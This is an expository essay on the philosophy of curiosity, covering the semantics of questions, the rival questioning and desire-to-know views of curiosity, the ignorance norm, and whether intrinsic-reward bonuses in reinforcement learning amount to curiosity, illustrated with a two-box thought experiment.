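# Curiosity as a desire to know the answer to a question, and whether reward bonuses in learning machines have it

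## Questions, curiosity and reward bonuses: the background

Curiosity, in the everyday sense, is wanting to find something out. Philosophers ask what kind of mental state it is and when a person ought to be in it. Several hold that its content is a question. On their view, someone who is curious who won the match stands in a relation to the question of who won, much as someone who believes that Ann won stands in a relation to a proposition. Engineers also use the word in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. There, "curiosity" means extra reward that the program's own algorithm computes, typically when a prediction turns out wrong or an observation brings new information. Researchers also call this extra reward an intrinsic reward, or a bonus.

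Whether the two uses of the word have much in common depends on what a question is and on what a bonus measures.

### What a question is

The English word "question" can mean a type of sentence, an act of asking, or the content that the sentence expresses. Haziza, in *Questioning and Addressee Knowledge*, distinguishes these three just as philosophers distinguish declarative sentences, assertions and propositions. "Where is Ann?" and its French translation are two sentences with the same content. A teacher who asks a class "How did the Cold War end?" and a student who asks a librarian the same question perform different acts with the same content. Only the content matters for curiosity, since a person can be curious without speaking, so from here on "question" means the content.

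The usual way to describe a question is by its answers. An answer is a proposition, treated here as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which it is true. Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, took a question to be the set of propositions that count as answers to it. "Who walks?" expresses a set containing the proposition that Mary walks, the proposition that John walks, and so on for everyone, and asking it sets up a choice among them. In the same scheme, an ordinary statement expresses a set with only one member.

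The phrase "count as answers" is the weak point in Hamblin's account. Someone who hears "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" might reply that Paul is coming, that only Paul and Nina are coming, or that some girls from class are. Hamblin's account counts only the first of these as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* objects that it is hard to find the criterion behind this distinction.

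Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, avoided the difficulty by admitting only complete answers, the propositions that settle a question fully. On their account a question is a partition, which divides all the possible worlds into non-empty cells so that every world falls into exactly one. Two worlds share a cell exactly when the question has the same complete answer in both, so each cell is one complete answer.

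A whether-question divides the possible worlds into two cells. "Did Ann come to the party?" separates the worlds in which Ann came from those in which she did not. "Who came to the party?" makes many more cells on its most natural reading, called mention-all, because a complete answer specifies whether each person came. If only Ann, Bob and Carla could have come, there are eight possible guest lists, from nobody to all three, and so eight cells. Combining three whether-questions, one per guest, produces the same eight cells. A complete answer to "Who came?" therefore settles whether Ann came, but knowing whether Ann came does not settle who came. The coarsest partition has a single cell, and Groenendijk and Stokhof refuse to call it a proper question because it leaves nothing to choose between. The finest partition gives every world its own cell and amounts to the question "What is the world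 like?"

Partitions also give a definition of having an answer. According to *Partitioning Logical Space* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1990), a question is open for a person as long as the set of worlds compatible with that person's information overlaps two or more cells, and it is answered once the set lies inside one. The news that Ann stayed at home rules out four of the eight cells of "Who came?", so it is a partial answer. If the set represents what a person believes, it may lie inside the wrong cell, in which case the person has a false answer. A set that represents what a person knows must include the actual world, so a known answer is true. More information can only shrink the set, so an answered question stays answered unless the person forgets.

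Partitions represent some questions badly. A tourist who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" wants the name of one shop, or perhaps a few. Somebody who plans to distribute foreign newspapers in the city might use the same sentence to ask for the full list. The tourist's question is a mention-some question, and Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, points out that it has nothing that counts as *the* answer, because several true propositions would each do. That the station sells the paper and that the airport sells it are both good answers, and both can be true at once, but the cells of a partition never overlap. Treating these as partial answers doesn't solve the problem, because "not at the bakery" is also a correct partial answer and doesn't tell the tourist where to buy a newspaper.

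A more recent approach, inquisitive semantics, allows answers to overlap. It counts as an answer any proposition that resolves the question, along with every stronger proposition, and keeps partitions as a special case. Even so, knowing one true answer may not be enough to know the answer to the question. Suppose Ann knows that store A sells the paper but wrongly believes that stores B and C do too. Haziza judges that Ann does not know where to buy the paper, although she knows a true answer. This is a difficulty for any rule about curiosity that depends on whether a person "knows the answer".

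### How a reinforcement learner works

In this field, an agent is whatever selects the actions, such as a program that plays a video game or the controller of a robot. Calling something an agent doesn't imply that it has a mind. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas describe the standard loop in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022). At each time step, the agent is in some state of its environment and performs an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives that state and a number called the reward. In many problems, the agent doesn't receive the full state but an observation that shows part of it, such as a camera image of one side of a room.

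A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts as 0.729 now.

Because an action's reward may come much later, many agents also learn to estimate value, the total discounted reward that will follow from a state or from a particular action in it. Under the best possible policy, the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. After each step, the learning algorithm moves its estimate partway toward this sum, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

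The agent's choices follow the estimate, which can lag behind the reward. Suppose an action has brought a reward of 1 every time, and its estimate, ignoring later rewards, is 1. Then the reward stops. If each new try moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward received, the estimate is still about 0.35 after ten unrewarded tries. An agent whose other actions have lower estimates will keep choosing this one for some time after the reward stops.

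In the ordinary case the reward comes from the task. The designers supply it, as a game score or as the distance to a goal, and Aubret and colleagues call it extrinsic. It works poorly where rewards are rare, since an agent that has never stumbled on one has nothing to learn from. This is the main reason for adding a bonus. The usual method is a weighted sum:

total reward = α × intrinsic reward + β × extrinsic reward

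The designer picks the weights α and β, and either may be zero. If β is zero, the agent learns from the bonus alone. In this simplest arrangement, the learning algorithm receives only the total, with nothing to mark which part came from the bonus.

Aubret and colleagues follow an older proposal by Oudeyer and Kaplan, on which a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what those pieces mean. The same observation can therefore produce a large bonus on the first visit and none on the hundredth. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on what the agent has met before. Aubret and colleagues class the search for food as extrinsically motivated, even though hunger arises inside the body. Intrinsic bonuses differ in what information is compared. A prediction-error bonus grows with the gap between what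 the agent predicted and what it observed, and an information-gain bonus grows with how far an observation changes or narrows the agent's beliefs.

### The two issues

The first issue is whether a bonus has anything like a question as its content. Philosophers disagree about how curiosity involves a question. On the questioning view, also called interrogativism, the content of curiosity is a question. Haziza defends the rival desire-to-know view, on which curiosity is a desire whose content is a proposition, such as that one come to know who won, or why dogs bark. On either view, though, a curious person is curious about some particular question, and it makes sense to ask which.

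A bonus is a number, so it can be about something only through the prediction or information measure from which the algorithm computes it. That prediction or measure concerns a target variable, such as the next camera image or the position of a ball. A variable divides up the possible worlds as a question does, with one cell for each value it might take. The question "What colour is the card?" and the variable *colour of the card* give the same partition. This is a reason to ask whether a bonus has a question, but the partition isn't enough to show that it has one in the sense in which a curious person does. The possible readings of a thermometer also partition the worlds, and nobody thinks a thermometer is curious about the temperature.

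The second issue is whether a bonus that continues after the answer is known breaks a norm of curiosity. "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game" sounds incoherent, and some philosophers defend an ignorance norm, the rule that one ought not to be curious about a question while knowing its answer. Nothing in the weighted sum above forces a bonus to stop once the answer is known.

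It could do so only if the question stays the same throughout and the agent's state deserves to count as knowledge of the answer. If the bonus continues because a new question has come up, there is no breach. Answering the second issue therefore requires at least part of an answer to the first, because we must be able to say which question the bonus concerned before we can say that the agent already had the answer.

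### The two boxes

In a simple imaginary set-up, an agent faces two closed boxes. The left box holds a card that is either red or blue and never changes. The right box also holds a red or blue card, but each time the agent closes the box, a mechanism inside replaces the card with a new one drawn at random. Each draw is equally likely to be red or blue, regardless of earlier draws.

The agent has two actions, opening the left box and opening the right one. When it opens a box, it sees the card inside, then closes the box before its next choice. It can open either box any number of times without penalty. Because there is no task, there is no extrinsic reward, and any reward the agent gets is a bonus. At first it has no information about the left card and treats red and blue as equally likely.

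"What colour is the card in the left box?" expresses one question with two cells, and a single look settles it permanently. The same sentence about the right box expresses a different question each time the agent closes that box, because the box then holds a new card whose colour the agent has not seen. Each of these questions also has two cells, and one look answers it completely.

Another question about the right box does not change: in what proportion does the mechanism draw red? This question has a cell for every proportion from 0 to 1, and the true answer is a half. An agent that starts out ignorant of the mechanism can approach this answer by counting cards, although no finite run of cards strictly rules out every other proportion. An agent whose designers built in the right proportion has the answer from the start, but is no better able to predict the next card.

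*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 intrinsic rewards in an experiment that closely resembles the boxes. The testbed has a single state and several actions. Each action draws a number from its own source, and a separate predictor for each source estimates that source's average. The agent receives no task reward and chooses which source to sample using only the intrinsic reward. A source may be easy to predict, may drift over time, or may be so noisy that there is nothing useful to learn from it. The left box is like a source with no noise or drift, and the right box is like one with noise but no drift.

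Linke and colleagues scored each predictor by how close it came to the true average of its source, not by how well it predicted the next draw, and they hid that score from the agent. The choice of measure matters a good deal for the right box. If red counts as 1 and blue as 0, a predictor of the average can settle near a half and be almost exactly right, while a predictor of the next card will continue to be wrong half the time.

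## The view that the content of curiosity is a question

Suppose a small child, not a program, stands in front of the left box and is curious what colour the card inside is. Defenders of both the questioning view and the desire-to-know view can agree that one look will satisfy her. They disagree about whether the content of her curiosity is the question itself or the proposition that she will come to know what colour the card is. Only the proposition involves knowledge, and much of the dispute is about whether a small child or a rat can have a state of mind whose content involves knowledge.

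### Curiosity without a concept of what satisfies it

In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) starts from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's argument that curiosity is not a desire for knowledge or true belief. Kvanvig reasoned that small children and animals can be curious without having either concept. He proposed instead that a curious person wants to *ascertain* whether something is so. But a child can also lack the concept of ascertaining, so the argument defeats Kvanvig's own proposal too.

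This argument also proves less than it seems to. When Aristotle was thirsty, he wanted H2O, although he had a different concept of the same stuff, and the content of his desire was that he drink water. Philosophers call a desire *de re* if it is for a thing under some concept or other, and *de dicto* if it is for the thing under one particular concept. Curiosity could be a *de re* desire for knowledge. The child at the box would then need some way of thinking about knowledge, but not necessarily the adult concept.

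Whitcomb thinks that even this asks too much of her. He considers four states that might satisfy curiosity (knowledge, true belief, justified belief and ascertaining) and finds it plausible for each that a creature could be curious without any concept of it. From these four he generalises to every candidate, including whichever one turns out to be right. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On the standard view, the content of a desire is a proposition that involves some concept of the desire's satisfier, as the content of thirst involves some concept of water.
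2. If this holds for every desire, and curiosity is a desire, then a creature with no concept of curiosity's satisfier cannot be curious.
3. Such a creature can be curious.
4. Curiosity is a desire, since it moves people to read and listen, and they can get what it is a desire for.
5. So the standard view fails for at least one desire, namely curiosity.

Whitcomb proposes that the content of curiosity is instead a question, because a curious person then needs concepts only for whatever the question is about. The child needs concepts of the card and its colour, but she needs a concept of knowledge only if she becomes curious about knowledge.

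The argument depends most on its third step, which Whitcomb supports with a judgement about cases, not experiments. The first step assumes that a creature must have a concept of knowledge to be in a state whose content is a proposition about knowledge. Haziza, the main critic of the questioning view, rejects that assumption.

### What people ask when they are curious

Whitcomb's second argument compares curiosity with belief. People express a belief by asserting its content. They express curiosity by asking a question, so by parity, the content of curiosity should be a question. A question is not a kind of proposition, because it has answers, which propositions lack, and is neither true nor false.

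People are also curious about things such as chairs or the mind, which don't look like questions. Whitcomb replies that people have beliefs about chairs too, and the contents of those beliefs are propositions. In the same way, being curious about a chair means having questions about it, such as what colour it is.

The parallel with assertion is suggestive, but people also ask questions for reasons other than curiosity. Haziza describes someone who needs a medication refill as soon as possible, and so needs to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open. This person may not be curious at all, but would still ask "Is the pharmacy open?" If they ask because of an ordinary desire to know, which has a proposition as its content, then a state can lead someone to ask a question without having that question as its content. The same could be true of curiosity.

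### Knowledge as the satisfier

On Whitcomb's account, the content of curiosity doesn't include what would satisfy it, so he has to argue separately for what does. He argues that only knowledge of the answer satisfies curiosity, just as only nourishment satisfies hunger. He calls curiosity "a desire at questions for knowledge", meaning that it is a desire, its contents are questions, and only knowledge satisfies it.

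The comparison with hunger separates satisfying a desire from merely ending it. Suppose a pill acts on the nervous system so that a hungry person feels well fed. Whitcomb denies that the pill satisfies the hunger, because hunger is a desire for nourishment, not for the impression of it. Kvanvig had held that, viewed from outside, curiosity is a desire for perceived truth, since conviction ends it. But if curiosity is like hunger, conviction alone doesn't satisfy it. A child who becomes wrongly convinced that the left card is blue may stop being curious without having satisfied her curiosity.

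Whitcomb argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, rather than for something weaker, because this explains several facts. It explains why "I know who won, but I'm curious who won" sounds wrong, and why there is something wrong with repeatedly checking an alarm clock you already know works. It also explains how someone can stop inquiring too early. Late at night, Whitcomb tends to believe that the grocery store is open without looking at any schedule. Even when the belief is true, he has stopped too early, like someone who stops eating before being nourished. Scientists also say that they need more research when they believe a result but don't yet know it. They repeat experiments in different places and with different methods, which makes it less likely that a theory is true only by luck.

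A justified true belief would explain many of these facts as well as knowledge does. Whitcomb argues against this alternative with a lottery example. Ann holds one ticket among an enormous number. The ticket is going to lose, and she is curious whether it will. It would be improper for her to replace her curiosity with a belief that it will lose, just because there are so many tickets. Yet the belief would be true, and Whitcomb counts it as justified, because Ann's evidence is as strong as anyone's evidence for an accepted scientific theory. He concludes that justified true belief is not enough to close an inquiry. Ann can still set the question aside before the draw, as long as she doesn't settle it by believing that the ticket will lose.

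A variant of the right box gives the same result. Suppose the mechanism draws red 999,999 times in a million on average. An onlooker who knows these odds has excellent grounds to expect red next time, but can still be curious about the card in the box now.

Beliefs that are true by luck raise another problem. Suppose a tourist drives through a district full of barn facades and happens to stop in front of the only real barn. Her belief that it is a barn is true and justified, but on the usual view she does not know it. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. Whitcomb has to say that the tourist shouldn't close the inquiry, which sounds harsh. He softens this by comparing her with a driver who misreads a 45 mile-an-hour sign as 55 because of an optical illusion. The driver is going too fast but has an excuse, and so does the tourist, who has good reason to think that she knows. Ann has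 no such excuse, since she is aware that she doesn't know whether her ticket will lose.

A rival proposal, that curiosity is satisfied by a justified belief that one knows the answer, explains this difference just as well. Whitcomb rejects it because it is more complicated and because it implies that a creature without the concept of knowledge could never satisfy its curiosity.

The lottery example is good evidence about when to believe, but weaker evidence about what satisfies curiosity. Whitcomb connects the two by supposing that curiosity drives inquiry as hunger drives eating, so an inquiry properly ends when the person gets what the curiosity was a desire for. Someone who doubts this can explain Ann's mistake by a rule about belief alone, for instance that one should believe only what one knows. Haziza's version of the example bears on curiosity more directly, because in it a ticket-holder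 can coherently report believing that the ticket lost, not knowing whether it did, and still being curious. Not every defender of the questioning view thinks that satisfying curiosity takes knowledge. Haziza quotes Peter Carruthers as holding that curiosity ends once a creature "learns or otherwise comes to believe" an answer.

Whitcomb also assumes that every question has exactly one answer, a simplification he hopes to remove later. The tourist's question from the previous section, about where to buy an Italian newspaper, is an exception.

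### The evidence from attitude reports

Friedman (2013), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, extends the questioning view to a family of states she calls interrogative attitudes: curiosity, wondering, inquiry, investigation and suspension of judgment. Her first evidence is the way people report these states. Alice can be curious about whether dogs wag their tails, or why, or when, but "Alice is curious that dogs wag their tails" is ungrammatical. "Know" and "remember" also allow "that" clauses. Alice can know why Carl left the party, and she can know that he left. A theorist can therefore hope to explain knowing why in terms of knowing that some proposition is true, but "curious" has no "that" report from which to start a similar explanation.

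Friedman warns against resting the case on grammar. People also report curiosity with plain nouns, as in "curious about dogs". The adjective normally needs the word "about", which never goes well with a "that" clause, so the absence of "that" clauses from reports of curiosity may be due to the preposition and not to the nature of curiosity. With a little effort, one can say that Alice is curious about the proposition that dogs wag their tails. And "Alice has beliefs about who robbed the bank" contains a question clause, but nobody concludes that the content of a belief is a question. Alice believes some proposition that bears on the question, and her curiosity might likewise have a content that bears on a question without being one. Friedman therefore argues by elimination, trying to show that each of the other possible contents fails.

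Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude*, gives a simple reason to think that being curious about a question is not an attitude to all the propositions that might answer it. She mainly discusses suspended judgment, but says that much of the reasoning covers curiosity too. Sulfur is one possible answer to the question of what the earth's core consists of. A person who has never heard of sulfur can't grasp that answer, and so can't have an attitude to it, but can still understand the question and be curious about it. The person grasps something more like a template, "the earth's core consists of *x*", than a list of possible answers.

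This argument works. The partitions in the previous section represent which answers would settle a question, but that doesn't imply that a curious person has all those answers in mind. The argument doesn't count against the desire-to-know view, though, because someone who has never heard of sulfur can also want to know what the earth's core consists of.

Friedman has another example against accounts that bring in knowledge. A traveller, convinced that introspection is unreliable, refuses to judge whether she knows when the train to Paris leaves. Friedman thinks that she can still suspend judgment about when it leaves. If so, an interrogative attitude doesn't require any belief about what one knows. Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, does not share the intuition and objects that refusing to have a belief is not the same as lacking it. A grieving father may refuse to believe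 that his son is dead and still believe it. Even if Friedman is right about the traveller, the case rules out only accounts that require a *belief* about one's own ignorance, since a traveller without that belief could still have a desire to know.

Having a question in mind is not enough for curiosity. A person can understand the question "When does the lecture start?" while already knowing the answer or not caring about it. Friedman therefore separates attitudes that merely have a question as their content, such as understanding it, from those that resemble asking it. The second kind involve an interest in the answer, and it is strange to have them when one already knows it. Curiosity is of this kind, but a person can be curious about a question for a lifetime and, perhaps reasonably, never do anything to answer it. Wondering, by contrast, is something a person does, and *Wondering on and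 with Purpose* (2022) argues that a person can do it without any desire to know the answer.

### Questioning in animal minds

Carruthers (2018), in *Basic Questions*, argues that questioning is a basic type of attitude that comes before language and is widespread among animals. In his view, children do not construct it from beliefs and desires as they develop, and it explains many kinds of exploratory search as well as curiosity. Most theorists had instead explained both curiosity and the asking of questions aloud as results of a desire for knowledge or true belief.

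*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a later paper that goes on to propose an account without questions, describes how the questioning attitude would work. An animal is in a desire-like state with a content such as *where it is*, *what that is* or *when food will arrive*, and this moves it to act in ways that tend to produce an answer. The animal doesn't need to represent knowledge, but it does need simple representations corresponding to "what", "where", "when" and "who". This requirement is not trivial. Bees can represent particular directions and distances, but representing *where* in general requires more.

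The same paper collects evidence that many animals seek information for its own sake. Monkeys and pigeons will give something up to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they can't affect it. Young rats in an unfamiliar maze run along the corridors, sniff into the corners and form a map as they go. In primates, new information engages the same brain mechanisms as other rewards. These findings are good reason to think curiosity doesn't need human sophistication. But they don't show that the content of the animals' state is a question, since a desire to know would produce the same behaviour.

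Another worry is that curiosity still requires a concept of knowledge, because its obvious trigger is the animal's recognition that it doesn't know something. Carruthers replied in 2018 that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal's representing its ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates this with a chimpanzee who hears one male threaten another. In her brain, one group of neurons represents a win by the dominant male and another a win by his opponent. Each group builds up activity and inhibits the other, and whichever reaches a threshold first becomes her prediction. If the dominant male is threatening an adolescent, the group representing his win reaches the threshold quickly and she loses interest. If the second-ranking male is threatening the dominant one, the two groups inhibit each other and neither reaches the threshold. This deadlock puts her into a state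 with the content *who will win*, and she looks up to watch, without anything in her brain having to represent that she doesn't know.

Curiosity often begins almost at once, but on this explanation the brain could register a failure to reach the threshold only after some time limit had passed. In 2021 Carruthers preferred an explanation in which a separate group of neurons signals ignorance and competes with the other groups from the start. This signal represents ignorance in a minimal way, but it needs no concept of knowledge and gives the animal no wider awareness of its own mind.

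Gradual learning is harder to explain on this view. A young rat explores less and less as it gets to know a maze. If its question is *what is around here*, seeing a single corner should answer it and end the exploration. The question could instead be more demanding, such as what the main landmarks are, in enough detail for the rat to find its way around. That question can be partly answered, just as learning whether one guest came partly answers who came to the party. But the rat would then have to represent a fairly complicated question, and Carruthers's account would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

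The questioning view gets most of its support from the premise that animals can't represent knowledge. Friedman relies on it when she says that very simple creatures can be curious or wonder without being able to represent their own state of knowledge. Masny objects that she gives no evidence, and that everyday talk is a poor guide, since people also ascribe emotions to robots. Much of the relevant research uses false-belief tasks, which test whether a subject expects others to act on mistaken beliefs. In one experiment, 15-month-old infants looked longer when a person who should have been mistaken about an object's location searched in the right place, as if this surprised them. Crows and chimpanzees have also passed tests of this kind. These results remain controversial, and they concern other minds, not the subject's own. They make the premise uncertain for apes and infants, but give little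 reason to doubt it for rats or pigeons.

### Curiosity as a desire to come to know

Haziza starts from the simplest version of the rival view, that to be curious who won is to want to know who won. This version is too simple. The pharmacy customer wants to know something without being curious, and so does an employee whose boss has sent her to count the stairs in a building. People can also want to keep knowledge they already have, as they can want to keep their jobs, and this isn't curiosity either.

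A case from Friedman's later work creates the opposite problem. Someone shows you a sealed box and tells you that knowing what is inside will kill you at once. You may be very curious about what is in it and still not want to know.

Haziza answers with three refinements. Curiosity is an intrinsic desire, meaning that the curious person wants knowledge at least partly for its own sake, which excludes the pharmacy and the stairs. It is a desire to *come* to know, so wanting to keep old knowledge doesn't count. It is also one desire among others, and a stronger one may override it. A person on a diet may want a lot of chocolate and still say "I don't want any", because the wish to avoid the calories is stronger. With the fatal box, the wish to stay alive likewise overrides the desire to know, but that desire is still there.

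This deals with the cases well. It also brings the two views closer together, since a desire that other desires can outweigh looks much like curiosity as Friedman describes it, which need not lead to inquiry.

Haziza's new evidence is a kind of report that philosophers had overlooked, in which people say they are curious to do something, such as meet the new neighbours or try a dessert. Being curious to do something seems to be a way of wanting to do it, since it would be odd to say that Ann is curious to see her brother's apartment but has no wish to see it. But people can want to do something without being curious to do it. "I'm curious to go to sleep" sounds puzzling until the speaker explains that every night brings a strange new experience. Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting, sees it, and a few days later wants to see it again for pleasure. By then she is no longer curious to see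 it, because she knows what it looks like. Haziza concludes that to be curious to do something is to want to do it in order to know the answer to some question.

As stated, this definition wrongly counts the pharmacy customer as curious to phone the pharmacy, because she wants to phone it in order to know whether it is open. Requiring that the person want the knowledge for its own sake fixes this. A defender of the questioning view can accept the repaired definition with one change, which is to treat the desire as something curiosity produces. If Ann is curious what the painting looks like and thinks that seeing it will tell her, she will want to see it. That desire has a proposition as its content, but the curiosity that produced it may still have a question as its content.

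A narrower piece of the evidence is harder for this view to explain. "Curious to know who won" seems to mean the same as "curious who won". People can say that they are curious what Ann is doing but not curious to *see* what she is doing, whereas they can't say that they are curious what she is doing but not curious to *know*. It is also odd to say "curious to guess" or "curious to be sure", although one can want to do either. This supports the claim that knowledge is what satisfies curiosity, and it suggests that speakers regard curiosity as a desire to know. It is weaker evidence about the content of the underlying state, especially in creatures that don't speak. Friedman's warning against inferring the nature of an attitude from the grammar of reports applies here as much as to her own examples.

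### Can a desire have a question as its content?

Whitcomb's theory combines the two views by treating curiosity as a desire whose content is a question. Haziza finds this implausible because people's desires have propositions as their contents, not questions. Someone who wants tea desires that they drink tea, and someone who wants to meet a friend desires that they meet the friend. Ann's desire to know what Bob is doing also differs from a desire to see what he is doing, because hearing about it from a neighbour could satisfy only the first. If the content of both desires were the question of what Bob is doing, their content would not distinguish them. And if the desire to see has a proposition as its content, it is hard to explain why the desire to know should be an exception.

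Whitcomb could reply that curiosity is a special type of desire, one that always has a question as its content and is satisfied by knowledge, while the desire to see is an ordinary desire with a proposition as its content. States of mind can differ in type as well as in content, as believing that it will rain differs from hoping that it will. The pharmacy case helps this reply, because it shows that curiosity is not just any desire to know. But the content of an ordinary desire explains what would satisfy it, whereas the type of state would have to explain what satisfies curiosity. That type begins to look like the attitude of its own kind that Carruthers describes. Haziza's objection is therefore a problem for Whitcomb's second claim only if Whitcomb holds that curiosity is a desire in the ordinary sense.

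According to Haziza, the argument from animals begs the question. People say that a cat is curious, but they also say that it wants to look out of the window, and looking is a state of the cat's mind too. If its behaviour is reason enough to call it curious, the same behaviour is reason enough to say that it wants to know. Carruthers also agrees that curious animals can detect their own ignorance and respond to it. Haziza proposes that an agent can have a state with a certain content, whatever concepts it lacks, if it can reliably detect whether that content is true and acts to make it true when it isn't. By this standard, an animal that detects whether it knows, and investigates when it doesn't, can want to know.

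If the standard is right, the first step of Whitcomb's argument fails, because a desire for knowledge wouldn't require a concept of knowledge. But the standard is very easy to meet. A thermostat detects whether a room is warm and turns on the heating when it isn't. In reinforcement learning, where an agent is whatever selects the actions, a thermostat could pass as an agent that wants the room to be warm. To avoid this, Haziza needs a stricter notion of agent or some further condition. Whitcomb needs a reason for holding that content always requires concepts. Neither supplies what is needed, so the animal cases don't decide between the two views.

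### What each view requires

The conditions for being curious differ from one view to another, though they have a common core:

- On every view, the creature's state concerns some question in particular and inclines the creature toward an answer, even if a stronger motive prevents any search. Knowing the answer, or something close to knowing it, satisfies the state.
- For Whitcomb, the state is a desire with the question as its content. The creature needs concepts of everything the question is about, but no concept of knowledge.
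- For Friedman, the creature must grasp the question, though not all its possible answers, and must have an interest in answering it.
- For Carruthers, the creature needs simple representations such as *what*, *where* and *who*, within a motivating state that its ignorance can trigger.
- For Haziza, the creature must want to come to know, at least partly for the sake of knowing. It must be able to detect whether it knows, but it need not have a concept of knowledge.

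## The norm against curiosity about what one already knows

Suppose the child from the previous section opens the left box, sees that the card is red and closes the box. She now knows the colour. If she is still curious what it is, something seems to have gone wrong, and defenders of the questioning view and the desire-to-know view can agree about that. Several philosophers explain this with the ignorance norm, which forbids curiosity about what one knows. Critics reply that people are often curious about things they know, because they can't always bring the answer to mind.

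### How philosophers state the norm

Jane Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) gives the best-known version of the norm, which is that, necessarily, "if one knows Q at t", then one "ought not have an IA ...". Q is a question, t is a time, and an IA is an interrogative attitude, so the norm covers wondering and inquiry as well as curiosity. To know Q is to know a complete answer to it, so someone who knows only that Ann stayed at home can still properly be curious who came to the party. Friedman doesn't decide exactly what type of fault it is to break the norm. She means at least that the person's state of mind is less than ideal in some respect, even if it is acceptable all things considered.

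Friedman's later paper *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) defends a stricter norm, Don't Believe and Inquire. It forbids people to be curious about a question, or to inquire into it, while they believe a complete answer. This is stricter because, on the usual view, anyone who knows an answer believes it, while many beliefs are not knowledge. A child who is wrongly convinced that the left card is blue, and is still curious about its colour, breaks only the stricter norm.

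Don't Believe and Inquire is a norm against believing an answer to a question while inquiring into that question. A person can comply by giving up either the belief or the inquiry, which is why philosophers say the norm has wide scope. For example, someone who finds a reason to doubt their belief can drop it and start inquiring again.

Other versions of the norm differ in what they forbid. In *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry* (2021), Sapir and van Elswyk apply it to inquiring, which they think requires an interrogative attitude. In *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* (2023), Whitcomb and Millson reach a similar norm from a branch of logic that studies how questions follow from statements. What a person knows "evokes" a question if it guarantees that the question has a true answer without entailing any particular one. For example, knowing that someone stole the tarts evokes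 the question of who did. If it is irrational to wonder about a question that one's knowledge doesn't evoke, it is irrational to wonder about any question whose answer one's knowledge entails.

That goes much further than Friedman's norm. The axioms a mathematician knows may entail a conjecture before anyone finds a proof, and on this version the mathematician is irrational to wonder whether the conjecture is true. Whitcomb and Millson use the principle to show that the logic can generate norms already under discussion, but they don't defend it, and they stress that judging people by such norms doesn't mean blaming them. Still, the mathematical case is a good reason to restrict the norm to answers that people know.

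### Odd sentences and repeated checks

The main evidence for the norm is how certain sentences sound. Friedman finds "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" awful, and thinks "Alice won the election, but I'm curious about who won" is just as bad or worse. Reports about other people or the past sound better. "Yesterday I wondered whether Bob went to the party, but I knew he went" makes sense, although it describes someone who was confused. Contradictory beliefs follow the same pattern. We can say that someone else believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, but a speaker who asserts both is close to incoherent. Friedman concludes that curiosity conflicts with knowledge much as a belief conflicts with its opposite.

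Archer, in *Wondering about What You Know* (2018), considers someone who says "I am wondering whether the bank is open, but I know it is" and is mistaken about knowing. This speaker doesn't breach the norm, yet the sentence sounds just as odd. The oddity must therefore come from claiming to have two attitudes that would together breach the norm. Archer offers this as a charitable reading of Friedman, but it also means that such sentences are evidence only about people who think they know. The hard cases involve people who know without realising it.

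Whitcomb offers further evidence from his own behaviour. He sometimes checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, though he knows well before the fifth check that it is working. He compares the extra checks to continuing to eat after being nourished. One could object that he wants reassurance or certainty and isn't curious. Whitcomb replies that the checks come with the feeling of wonder that often accompanies curiosity. If someone asked whether he knew the alarm was set, he would sheepishly admit that he did and call himself neurotic, rather than say that he wanted to be certain.

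This reply depends on one person's description of his own feelings, and anxiety may be hard to tell apart from wonder. The alarm clock is still a useful example, because Whitcomb hasn't forgotten anything and the answer is in plain view when he inquires.

*Curiosity and Mental Search* (Smith 2025), which rejects the norm, describes a calmer case. Ben knows that Daniel Craig starred in *Layer Cake* and *Munich* before he played James Bond. Ben still becomes curious about what Craig's earlier starring roles were, looks them up on his phone and reads what he already knew. Asher does the same, but without already knowing the answer. The norm explains why Ben's behaviour is odd and Asher's is ordinary.

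### Deriving the norm from what curiosity is for

Whitcomb derives the norm from his view that knowledge is what satisfies curiosity. He argues that it is illegitimate to have a desire while also having the one thing that satisfies it. Being curious about what one already knows is therefore wrong "for the same reason, whatever it is" as being hungry while nourished.

The phrase "whatever it is" obscures the difference between a feeling that misleads and one that a person ought not to have. Someone who still feels hungry after a large meal has a misleading appetite, but it is less clear that she *ought not* to feel hungry. Smith mentions a related complaint, that people often can't control whether they feel curious or whether they know something. A norm against acting on the curiosity would avoid this difficulty, since people have more control over what they look up than over what they feel.

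Another derivation starts from the idea that curiosity has an aim. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, and many mean that one ought to believe only what is true. If curiosity aims at knowledge in the same sense, one ought not to be curious about what one already knows. Smith quotes Sapir and van Elswyk as calling the norm "pretty boring and mundane" if knowledge is the aim of inquiry. But the notion of an aim is hard to make precise, and according to Smith, Jane Friedman has since come to doubt that it makes sense to say that inquiry aims at anything.

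In 2017 Friedman explained the norm differently. On her account, being curious about a question involves treating it as open, but knowing the answer closes it, so someone who is curious about what they already know treats a closed question as open. She identifies this openness with suspended judgment, an attitude of neutrality about the answer, which means that everyone who is curious about a question has suspended judgment about it. Since knowing involves believing, someone who knows the answer and is still curious is both committed to an answer and neutral about it.

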